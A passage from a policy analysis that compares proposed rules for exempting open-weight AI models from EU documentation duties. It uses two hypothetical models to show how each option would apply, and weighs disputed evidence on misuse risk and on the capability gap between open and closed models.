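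| No exemption, duties scaled to control | No: officials must judge what each developer can do | There is no exemption to claim, but it may understate its control | No, unless duties also depend on size | No |
| Present rule, enforced | Mostly: licence and weights are public, compute may not be | Yes: it can disclose little beyond the weights | Yes, if they use a free licence and don't monetise | Sometimes: below 10^25 operations, unless the Commission designates them |

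### Two models

Suppose a university trains a model called Plover with 5 × 10^23 operations, publishes its weights, data, code and test results under Apache 2.0, and supplies it commercially. If the supply were not commercial, the university might have no duties for an exemption to waive.

A large company distils a model called Osprey from a bigger closed one, using 8 × 10^24 operations by the official count. Osprey is only a few months behind the best closed models at hacking. The company releases it under Apache 2.0 with instructions and the compulsory training summary, but without its training code or test results.

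| Proposal | Plover | Osprey |
|---|---|---|
| OSI's definition | Exempt | Must write the documentation |
| Graded by component | Files only what it hasn't published | Must document its data and tests |
| Small developers only | Exempt | Must write the documentation |
| Capability threshold | Exempt | Loses the exemption, and has safety duties if the threshold triggers them |
| No exemption, duties scaled to control | Must write documentation, much of which is already public | Documentation and strict testing before release |
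| Present rule, enforced | Exempt | Exempt, unless the Commission designates it |

Most of the options spare Plover, so the choice matters mainly for Osprey. A stricter definition of openness would require Osprey's developer to write more documents, but not to find out how well the model can hack. A capability threshold would require the developer to find this out only if crossing it brought safety duties as well as ending the exemption.

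Lawmakers could combine several proposals by exempting small and non-profit developers, letting larger ones publish documents instead of filing them, and ending both kinds of relief at a fixed capability threshold that also triggers safety duties. This would be stricter on Osprey than the present rule is, and no stricter on Plover. But it would depend on reliable tests and on AI Office staff able to judge the results.

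### Values and unknown facts

Some of the disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is uncertain. AI Frontiers argues that regulators should have confident evidence of danger before they restrict a model, whereas Özcan and colleagues want developers to have credible evidence of safety before they release one. Better tests would leave fewer doubtful cases but would not settle who should bear the risk in those that remain. People also disagree about whether an exemption should reward sharing or relieve hardship. A rich company that published everything about a harmless model would be exempt under the OSI's definition but not under a rule for small developers.

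Other disagreements are about facts. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological misuse, one by the US National Academies of Sciences and one by the research organisation RAND. Both found that making a biological weapon with AI still required substantial expertise. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools, while RAND examined general language models and was much more worried. Models have improved since then, so a regulator setting a capability threshold would need newer results for each kind of threat.

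It is also unclear how far open models are behind closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says the gap is narrowing and cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute of four to seven months for cyber abilities. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), written by an employee of a company that serves open-weight models, says the gap is probably widening. The two may be describing different gaps, because danielms compares open models with those that leading developers use internally, which are ahead of anything the public can use.

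A capability threshold would be more useful if regulators had longer between finding a dangerous ability and seeing it in a model that anyone can download. They may have four months if they can test only the closed models that companies release. If they can test internal models too, they will have longer to design a test and decide where the exemption should end.
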